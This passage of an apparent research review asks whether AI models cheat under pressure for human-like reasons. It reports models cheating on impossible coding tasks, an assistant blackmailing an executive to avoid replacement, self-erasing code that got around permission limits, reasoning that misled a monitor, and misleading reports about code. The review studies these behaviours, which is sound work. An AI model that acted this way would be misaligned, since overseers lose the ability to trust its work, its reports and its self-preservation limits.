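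They then steered the model on a set of impossible coding tasks like the one above. The more "desperate" they added, the more often it cheated, from about 5% of the time at the low end of the range to about 70% at the high end. Adding "calm" reduced cheating.

This is much stronger evidence than the readings, because the tasks and instructions didn't change. But it doesn't show how much cheating the pattern causes in ordinary use. The amount added artificially may be larger than any natural rise, and it may produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training. A more informative test would measure how much the pattern rises in ordinary runs, then add or subtract only that amount.

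Nor is "calm" a free remedy. Rust reports that activating "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more likely to agree with inaccurate statements.

### Cheating without an emotional tone

When Anthropic's researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated more and its text became agitated, with lines such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text showed no visible emotion and the reasoning seemed composed and methodical.

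A user therefore can't rely on a calm tone as a sign of honest work, though reading the text is still useful because it might describe the shortcut. Researchers who count anxious phrases can also miss a change in the model's internal state. Anthropic warns against training models to suppress emotional language, because they might learn to hide the state without losing it.

### Blackmail with seven minutes left

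The researchers saw related behavior in a scenario where Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" pattern first activated when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It later spiked as the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain" and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

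Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when the model was steered towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to 0% when it was steered in the opposite direction. The released model rarely behaves this way.

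The seven-minute deadline is only one of the pressures on Alex, who also faces the threat of replacement and has an opportunity for blackmail. The researchers changed the internal pattern but not the deadline, so the result doesn't show how much the deadline contributed.

Other emotions had less obvious effects. Increasing "anger" moderately led to more blackmail, but increasing it a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. So not all unpleasant emotions push the model towards misconduct, and some may reduce it.

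### Tests on other models

Other researchers have looked for the same patterns in open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's method as closely as possible on Gemma 2 27B, a model that had not been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models with far fewer stories.

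Both studies found the two main directions along which the 171 patterns differ and compared them with people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | First direction and pleasantness | Second direction and intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
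| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The match with pleasantness is fairly consistent, although the figures for the last two models are inflated because they come from whichever layer matched best. The match with intensity is less reliable. For those two models, the correlation with intensity was at most 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories. For Gemma 2, it typically fell to 0.43 when Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions.

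A sensible arrangement of emotion representations is also weak evidence that a model uses them. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness in Gemma's stored representations of single tokens, before the model had processed any context. Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by the arrangement in Claude and treat it as a basic check.

Hollowell also found that most of the passages that activated Gemma's "desperate" pattern most strongly had no relevant emotional content. The pattern peaked on words such as "don't" and "couldn't", and one of the passages came from a patent for a combustion engine. Over whole passages, the 171 patterns generally did pick out emotional text. A single spike in "desperate" is therefore weaker evidence than a rise after each failed attempt, as in Claude's coding task.

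Neither study tried steering, and those that did had mixed results. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the output of every model tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Some of the changes, such as Chinese text or emoji, may reflect disruption more than emotion. A forum post, *does gpt 2 have a fear direction*, reports that GPT-2 has a clear "fear" pattern, but that adding it had no coherent effect and subtracting it broke the model's writing.

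The evidence from other companies' models therefore supports the existence of these patterns much better than their effect on cheating.

### Whether "desperate" is the right name

None of these experiments shows that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. They use the term "functional emotions" for behavior that is modeled on an emotional person's and driven by these internal patterns. Rust compares this with computer memory, which stores information without experiencing remembering, but thinks another word would be less confusing than "emotion".

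Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, argue that even the functional claim goes too far. They write that an emotion such as fear has no single consistent pattern of brain activity in people, and that it reorganizes how a person thinks by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions. In Claude, they see one fixed pattern per emotion and no such reorganization, so they conclude that the model has learned to represent emotion concepts.

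The first objection is reasonable, since averaging 1,200 stories will produce one pattern per word even if the cases vary a lot. The second goes further than the evidence. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the structure of a model's computation is fixed, but steering changes the activations, and the shares of attention within that structure depend on them. Researchers could measure whether adding the pattern for "desperate" makes a model attend to less of its input or run fewer checks before it answers.

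Peiris proposes that the patterns track situations. When an agent has run out of options, people often call its situation "desperate". A pattern derived from stories about desperation would then rise as options run out and fall when any way forward appears, including a cheat. Steering could work for the same reason, by making the model continue as if it had no options left.

This explains the coding example at least as well as emotion does. Peiris's other arguments are less convincing. One is that real desperation should be visible in the text, but a desperate person can act calmly. Another is that in Mythos Preview, positive emotion patterns increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, whereas desperation preceded cheating. But negative emotions can differ in their effects, as "nervous" and "desperate" did in the blackmail scenario.

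Anthropic's article anticipates part of these criticisms. It argues that "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern with demonstrated effects, and that people who refuse to use psychological terms may miss important behavior. That is a good reason to study the pattern, but it doesn't settle whether the pattern represents an emotion or a situation. Researchers could test this by deriving a second pattern from unemotional stories about people with no options left, then checking whether it predicts and causes cheating better than "desperate" does.

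The answer affects whether a rise in "desperate" could serve as an early warning of misconduct, as Anthropic suggests. Peiris points to episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done, for example with code that got around a restriction on its permissions and then erased itself. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes uses internal features linked to concealment and doesn't report the emotion patterns. If those patterns stayed flat while the model hid its actions, a monitor that tracked only desperation would have missed the concealment.

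## Whether models take shortcuts for the reasons people do

A model can take the same shortcut as a person for different reasons. When the "desperate" pattern rises in Claude and the model then cheats on a coding task, it may look like a stressed programmer doing the same, but psychologists disagree about whether pressure makes people cheat.

### How wishes and hurry affect people's reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Someone who wants to keep a copy of the secret papers has a directional goal when reading the contract, and might look harder for an exception to clause 7 than someone with nothing to gain.

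Kunda argues that people search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and accept it only if they can build a case that might persuade a neutral observer. For example, people who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than failures. People don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that they could have made a case for the opposite conclusion.

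Wanting to be accurate usually makes people more careful. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions. But in one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions relied more on irrelevant information, apparently because they thought about it harder. The models that Gema and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they reasoned for longer about counting fruit.

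In experiments with people, time pressure strengthened biases such as reliance on first impressions. The participants had no reason to prefer one conclusion over another, so the effect doesn't depend on wanting a particular answer.

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes another possible motive, the need for closure, which is a desire for a definite answer, whatever it is. This need leads people to settle on an answer as soon as possible (urgency) and then hold on to it (permanence). Kruglanski's web page *The Need for Closure* lists time pressure, fatigue, noise and alcohol among the conditions that may bring on this closed-mindedness.

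When Laban and Hayashi split requests across several turns, models proposed full solutions too early and kept relying on them after the user had supplied the missing details. This can look like a need for closure, but the models were under no time pressure, and a model trained mostly on complete requests might do the same without any desire for closure.

Psychologists had a similar problem when studying people. In the 1970s, critics argued that every experiment on motivated reasoning could be explained without appealing to motives. People might draw flattering conclusions about themselves because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Kunda thinks the dispute lasted so long partly because researchers hadn't studied how a motive would change someone's reasoning.

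### Whether time pressure makes people less honest

In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) had students roll a die under a cup, where only they could see it. Students could earn more money by reporting a higher number. The researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but honest reports should average about 3.5.

In the first experiment, students rolled three times but had to report the first roll. In the second, they rolled once. Half of the students had a time limit of 20 seconds in the first experiment and 8 seconds in the second.

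| Experiment | Average report with a time limit | Average report without one |
|---|---|---|
| Three rolls, report the first | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| One roll | 4.38 | 3.42 |

Shalvi and colleagues conclude that people's first impulse is to serve themselves and that they need time to resist it. They also think the extra rolls gave students an excuse. A student who rolled a two and then a six could report the six and feel that this wasn't quite a lie. Without a time limit, the students who rolled only once showed no sign of lying.

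Each experiment included only 72 people. In the second, the difference between the groups was 0.96 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8. The researchers also left out six people who missed the time limits, which could bias the results in the same way as leaving out a model's unfinished runs.

Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020), in *Does Honesty Require Time?*, repeated the single-roll experiment with 428 people and found that time pressure didn't increase cheating. Their data were 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. Unlike the original researchers, they had tested people in large groups, so they ran the experiment again with 297 people in small groups and still found that time pressure made no difference.

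Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, combined 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. All the experiments tried to make people rely on intuition, but only 14 did this with time pressure. Relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the lie harmed nobody in particular, for example by using up the research budget, but had no significant effect when the lie hurt a specific person.

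Even the 46% is uncertain, because 30 of the 73 experiments tried to tire people out or drain their self-control. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) warn in *The science of honesty* that such methods have become highly controversial. They suggest that most people are honest by default and a minority dishonest, and that pressure may push each person further towards their default. They also cite evidence that hurried people tell the truth more often when they can't quickly work out which lie would benefit them.

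It is therefore not well established that time pressure makes people dishonest, so if a deadline leads a model to cheat more, we can't conclude that it is behaving like a typical person.

### How haste causes errors without a motive

People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster. Psychologists often describe this speed-accuracy trade-off with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence:

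1. The total starts at zero.
2. Evidence pushes it towards the right answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s pushes it both ways.
3. The person gives the right answer if the total reaches a, or the wrong answer if it reaches −a first.

The boundary a represents how much evidence the person requires before deciding. The error rate is

E = 1/(1 + exp(2va/s²))

To see why, let x be the running total and k stand for 2va/s². The quantity exp(−2vx/s²) starts at 1, and its average stays at 1 as evidence comes in. When the person decides, this quantity equals exp(k) after an error and exp(−k) after a correct answer. So

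E × exp(k) + (1 − E) × exp(−k) = 1

and solving for E gives the formula.

If va/s² is 1.5, the error rate is 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. Someone in a hurry might halve the boundary, which cuts the average decision time to about a third but raises the error rate to 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. The person makes nearly four times as many mistakes without preferring either answer.

A wish for a particular answer would have a different effect. Suppose it adds a constant push towards the convenient answer, one third as strong as the evidence. The drift then rises to 4v/3 when the convenient answer is right and falls to 2v/3 when it is wrong. The table shows the error rates.

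| Situation | Convenient answer is right | Convenient answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time, no wish | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| In a hurry, no wish | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Plenty of time, with a wish | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| In a hurry, with a wish | 11.9% | 26.9% |

With plenty of time, the wish raises the average error rate only from 4.7% to 6.9%, assuming the convenient answer is right half the time. An experimenter who counted only errors could easily miss this effect. But the wish makes errors more than six times as common when the convenient answer is wrong as when it is right.

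In the last row, haste widens the gap between the two columns from 10 percentage points to 15, although the push towards the convenient answer is the same. If a model favours the convenient answer more under a deadline, its bias may therefore be unchanged, and the deadline may have left it with less evidence to outweigh that bias.

A language model doesn't literally add up evidence in this way, but the calculation shows what we should expect from haste alone. It also shows why a need for closure is hard to detect, since someone who just wants to finish would lower the boundary and make the same errors as someone who stops early for any other reason.

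### Four signs of a motivated shortcut

To show that a model took a shortcut because of something like a directional goal, researchers should look for four signs:

1. **Errors lean towards the convenient answer.** If the model has only lost capacity, its errors shouldn't depend on which answer is convenient.
2. **The model represents the better answer.** It might give that answer when nothing is at stake, or researchers might find it in the model's activations. Otherwise the model may simply not know better.
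3. **The lean grows with the incentive.** The model should lean further when the convenient answer is worth more, even though the evidence and the time allowed are the same.
4. **The stated reasons don't drive the choice.** If researchers remove the reason that the model gave, it should reach the same conclusion and give a different reason.

In the contract, clause 7 comes before clause 9, so a model that stops early will tend to answer that the company must destroy the papers. If that is also the convenient answer, an error caused by stopping early will look like a preference for convenience. Researchers should therefore also run a version that keeps the clauses in the same order but makes keeping a copy the convenient answer.

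The incentive mustn't carry information about the answer either. If a client says they would love to keep a copy, that could reasonably be taken as a sign that the client knows about an exception. A bonus for an answer chosen by coin toss would give the model an incentive but no evidence.

For the fourth sign, Kunda's theory also predicts that removing one excuse will make little difference if others are available, but removing every plausible excuse will reduce the lean. Shalvi and colleagues expected roughly this when they took away the extra die rolls.

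A model that knowingly breaks a rule to earn a reward could show all four signs, because it might lie about its reasons. To tell this apart from motivated reasoning, researchers also need to know whether the incentive changed the model's judgment or only its action.

### Motivated reasoning that training produced

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to prefer one kind of answer, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. In one version, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the others, they rewarded it for recommending the safer or the riskier of two options, or the earlier or the later of two payments.

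As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to support what it had learned to do. In one case it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to social change. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning), and the ratings rose in all five versions. One researcher also rated 50 examples from one version, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's.

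The first sign is clear in two models with opposite training. A model trained to choose safe options justified them when the principles asked for risk, and a model trained to take risks did the reverse. The two models faced the same kinds of choices, so a general weakness in reasoning can't explain both results.

The evidence for the third sign is less direct. The lean grew with more training, and training a model more is like strengthening a person's wish, but Howe and Carroll didn't vary what the model stood to gain from a particular answer.

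They also didn't test whether the model still represented the answer that the principles required, or whether changing its stated reasons would change its answer. In the main experiment, they asked the model which response it believed was correct, and then had it work through the principles. This invites it to justify a choice it has already made. When they told it simply to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

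Gemini's ratings are also limited because Gemini had access to the principles, and its ratings closely tracked how often the model broke them. Gemini may therefore have been partly rating violations of the principles rather than the quality of the reasoning.

Howe and Carroll also tested whether the reasoning could mislead a monitor, a second model that checks the first one's work. Their monitor, the original Llama 3 8B, correctly flagged some answers as violations when it saw only the answer, but approved them when it also saw the reasoning. These cases became more common as training went on. When the monitor was Gemini, a stronger model, the reasoning misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

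This experiment shows that training can give a model a bias that it then defends with poor arguments. Because the experiment had no time pressure, it doesn't show whether a deadline would produce or strengthen such a bias.

### Predicting an answer before the model starts reasoning

The best evidence for the fourth sign comes from Mirtaheri and Belkin's *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026). They gave three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint presented one option as an expert's opinion, as the model's own earlier answer, or as the correct choice in a formatting tag.

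A reply counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option. Replies whose reasoning mentioned the hint were excluded, because the aim was to study hidden influence. The models rarely switched to an option that the hint hadn't suggested, so the change in wording alone can't explain most of the switches.

The researchers then trained probes, small programs that make predictions from a model's activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could partly predict whether it would switch, with average scores from 65% to 82%. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen motivated reply above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing would score 50%.

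It is harder to tell whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have given it without the hint. On this task, probes applied to the model's activations before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which had the full reasoning text, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. The activations therefore contained information about the hint's influence that GPT-5 nano didn't find in the text.

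Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked the hint through Qwen's reasoning on one set of exam questions. At the start, a probe identified which of four options the hint had suggested, with 99% accuracy. Its accuracy fell close to chance in the middle and rose again to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even when its reasoning never mentions the hint.

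However, the model gains nothing by choosing the hinted option, so the hint isn't an incentive. An expert's opinion is also a reason to think that an option is correct, so following it could be sensible, although the model should say so. "Motivated" here means that a hidden influence changed the answer, which is broader than Kunda's meaning.

The early predictions also don't prove that the model had already chosen its answer. A model that is unsure about a question is probably more likely to follow a hint, so a probe might predict the switch by detecting that uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause the switch.

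They didn't vary time pressure either. Researchers could repeat the experiment with different reasoning budgets. They would have to interpret the results carefully, because a model with less room to reason might follow hints more often only because it has gathered less evidence of its own, as in the last row of the drift-diffusion table.

### Shortcuts and excuses in imagined dilemmas

Ozer and Nti tested incentives more directly in their workplace dilemmas. Each dilemma had an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped or quietly using another team's computers. The seven models answered half of the dilemmas as themselves. For the other half, the prompt told them to assume human-like impulses, including stress, frustration and a drive for self-preservation.

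When answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When the prompt told them to assume human-like impulses, they chose it in 64 of 700. DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 63 of the 65 shortcuts and Gemini for the other two. The two Claude models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi never chose one. Telling the models to assume a drive for self-preservation therefore had no visible effect on most of them.

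The dilemmas had five levels of pressure: none, time pressure, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. When the prompt gave models human-like impulses, each step up raised the odds of a shortcut by 40%. DeepSeek took the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas with no pressure and 65% under the shutdown threat. This looks like the third sign, although the threat matters to a model mainly if it adopts the self-preservation drive in the prompt.

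Models that took shortcuts also made excuses for them. Ozer and Nti looked for seven "techniques of neutralization", the justifications that criminologists find in offenders' accounts. Shortcut answers contained an average of 3.23 techniques, compared with 0.02 in honest answers from the same three models. Of the shortcut answers, 98% contained a denial of responsibility and 94% contained a claim of necessity. In 44%, the model put off the problem, as when Qwen skipped a failing test and wrote, "It's one rare edge case. I'll fix it later."

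The gap between 3.23 and 0.02 is not very surprising, because a model that answers honestly has nothing to excuse. A fairer comparison would use shortcuts that the rules allow. If models gave just as many justifications for those, the justifications would be better evidence of how models explain unusual choices than of how they get around a rule.

Some of the excuses also repeat the prompt. DeepSeek wrote that a one-day delay "seems minor compared to my own survival", after the prompt had told it to assume a drive for self-preservation. It might have been playing the role it was given rather than expressing a motive of its own.

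The reasons models gave for refusing may be more informative. GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons in 88 of its 100 refusals with human-like impulses and never relied on the risk of getting caught. DeepSeek relied mainly on that risk in 17 refusals and Qwen in 36. If these reasons drove their choices, the note about a human auditor in the coding tasks should have affected DeepSeek and Qwen most. But it reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 and made little difference to the other two.

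This is some evidence for the fourth sign, because the reasons the models gave poorly predicted what changed their behavior. The evidence is indirect because the models gave those reasons in imagined dilemmas but cheated in real coding tasks.

### Lost capacity

Several other explanations fit the earlier results without assuming that the models had a motive. The simplest is lost capacity, which best explains the effects of padded inputs, tight caps on reasoning and hard interrupts. In Du and colleagues' experiments, for example, blank spaces lowered accuracy even though they gave the models no reason to prefer a wrong answer.

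Lost capacity doesn't explain panic after a request to hurry, or cheating by agents that had recognized the faulty test.

### Imitation of human text

Models learn from text in which people under pressure cut corners and make excuses. A model may continue that pattern when its situation resembles theirs. Ozer and Nti think the models probably learned their excuses from human text.

Imitation fits the role-played dilemmas especially well, since the prompt asked the models to take on human impulses. It may also explain why models predict that tasks will take about as long as they would take a person. Even the effect of adding the "desperate" pattern could come from imitation, if the pattern makes the model act like the characters in the stories it was derived from.

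If models take shortcuts because they imitate people, they should take more of them when a situation sounds more like a human story, even if the rewards don't change. Researchers could check this by describing the same faulty test as a crisis at a small company and as a dry list of requirements, with equal credit for passing it.

Later training probably helps explain why Claude Opus and Sonnet never cheated in the coding tasks while Gemini always did. All of these models presumably learned from many of the same kinds of text, so imitation alone doesn't explain the difference.

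Imitation and motivated reasoning can also be hard to separate. A model could learn to copy the way people search for arguments that favor a convenient conclusion, as well as the excuses they give. It might then show all four signs. Whether that copied process counts as a motive depends partly on how "motive" is defined, but a user would have the same reason to distrust the answer either way.

### Compliance with an implied request

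A model may change its answer because it takes the prompt as a request for a different one. This is the most likely explanation for most of the rise in impatience when Ozer and Nti repeated their questionnaire in the same chat. They compare the change with sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards what it infers the user wants.

It could also explain why models answer immediately when asked to hurry, and some of the cases where they followed hints in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment. A model that sees option B tagged as correct might take the tag as an instruction to choose B.

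If a model is complying with what it thinks the user wants, a clearer request should change its behavior. In the coding tasks, no agent cheated after the researchers explained that the specification came first, so the models may have assumed until then that the user cared most about passing the tests. But this doesn't account for misleading reports, such as Gemini's implying that its code followed the specification when it didn't, because a model that thought the user wanted the special case would have no need to hide it.

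### Instrumental choice

A model may also take a shortcut because it is the most effective way to reach the measured goal. Ozer and Nti say that a model could make the same choice as a person for this reason, without feeling temptation or stress. Unlike motivated reasoning, this doesn't require the model to misjudge anything. A contract agent could correctly determine that a lawyer has to sign the review and still file it unsigned because it predicts that a late review will score zero.

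This fits agents that used a forbidden tool after the permitted one failed. It also fits most of the cheating on coding tasks, where the agents recognized that the test was wrong. In Kunda's account, a motivated reasoner would tend to convince itself that the test was right. Some agents moved in that direction, as when DeepSeek called the tests "the source of truth", but this was an argument about which instruction to follow, not about what the specification required.

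If models cheat as an instrumental choice, their cheating should depend on what they expect to gain or lose by it. GPT-5.6 and Kimi fit this prediction, since both cheated less when they knew a person would review their changes. But the shutdown threat didn't increase cheating, although it should have given the models more reason to cheat if they took it seriously. Anthropic's steering results are also hard to explain by incentives alone, because steering toward "desperate" increased cheating when the task and its rewards stayed the same.

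To distinguish instrumental choice from motivated reasoning, researchers could ask the contract agent afterwards whether the rules required a signature, and ask the same question of a second copy of the model that had nothing to gain. If both say yes, the first agent knowingly broke the rule. If only the second says yes, the incentive seems to have changed the first agent's judgment, or the agent is lying to cover up what it did. Its activations might help show which. The agents in *PropensityBench* could identify the forbidden tool when asked, so they apparently hadn't persuaded themselves that the rule didn't apply.
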